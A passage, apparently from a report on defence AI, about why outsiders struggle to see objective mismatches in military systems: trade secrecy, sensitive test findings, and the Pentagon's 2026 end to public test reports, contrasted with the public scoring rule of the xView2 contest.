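Outsiders cannot easily judge how often defence programmes find an objective mismatch, or what their managers do about it. Test findings may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and contractors regard much of the training information as a trade secret. When a programme corrects a mismatch early, the only record may be a changed line in a configuration file.

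Official reports have also become harder to obtain. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon ended its public test reports in August 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that month to ask why he had classified previously unclassified reports, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Even the old reports might not have helped much, since a reader would have needed the contractor's selection metric as well as the count of missed targets.

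Contests are easier to study than fielded systems. The xView2 scoring rule and some competitors' training choices were public, so outsiders could compare the rule with the needs of rescue teams. For a fielded system, usually only the contractor and the programme office have that information.
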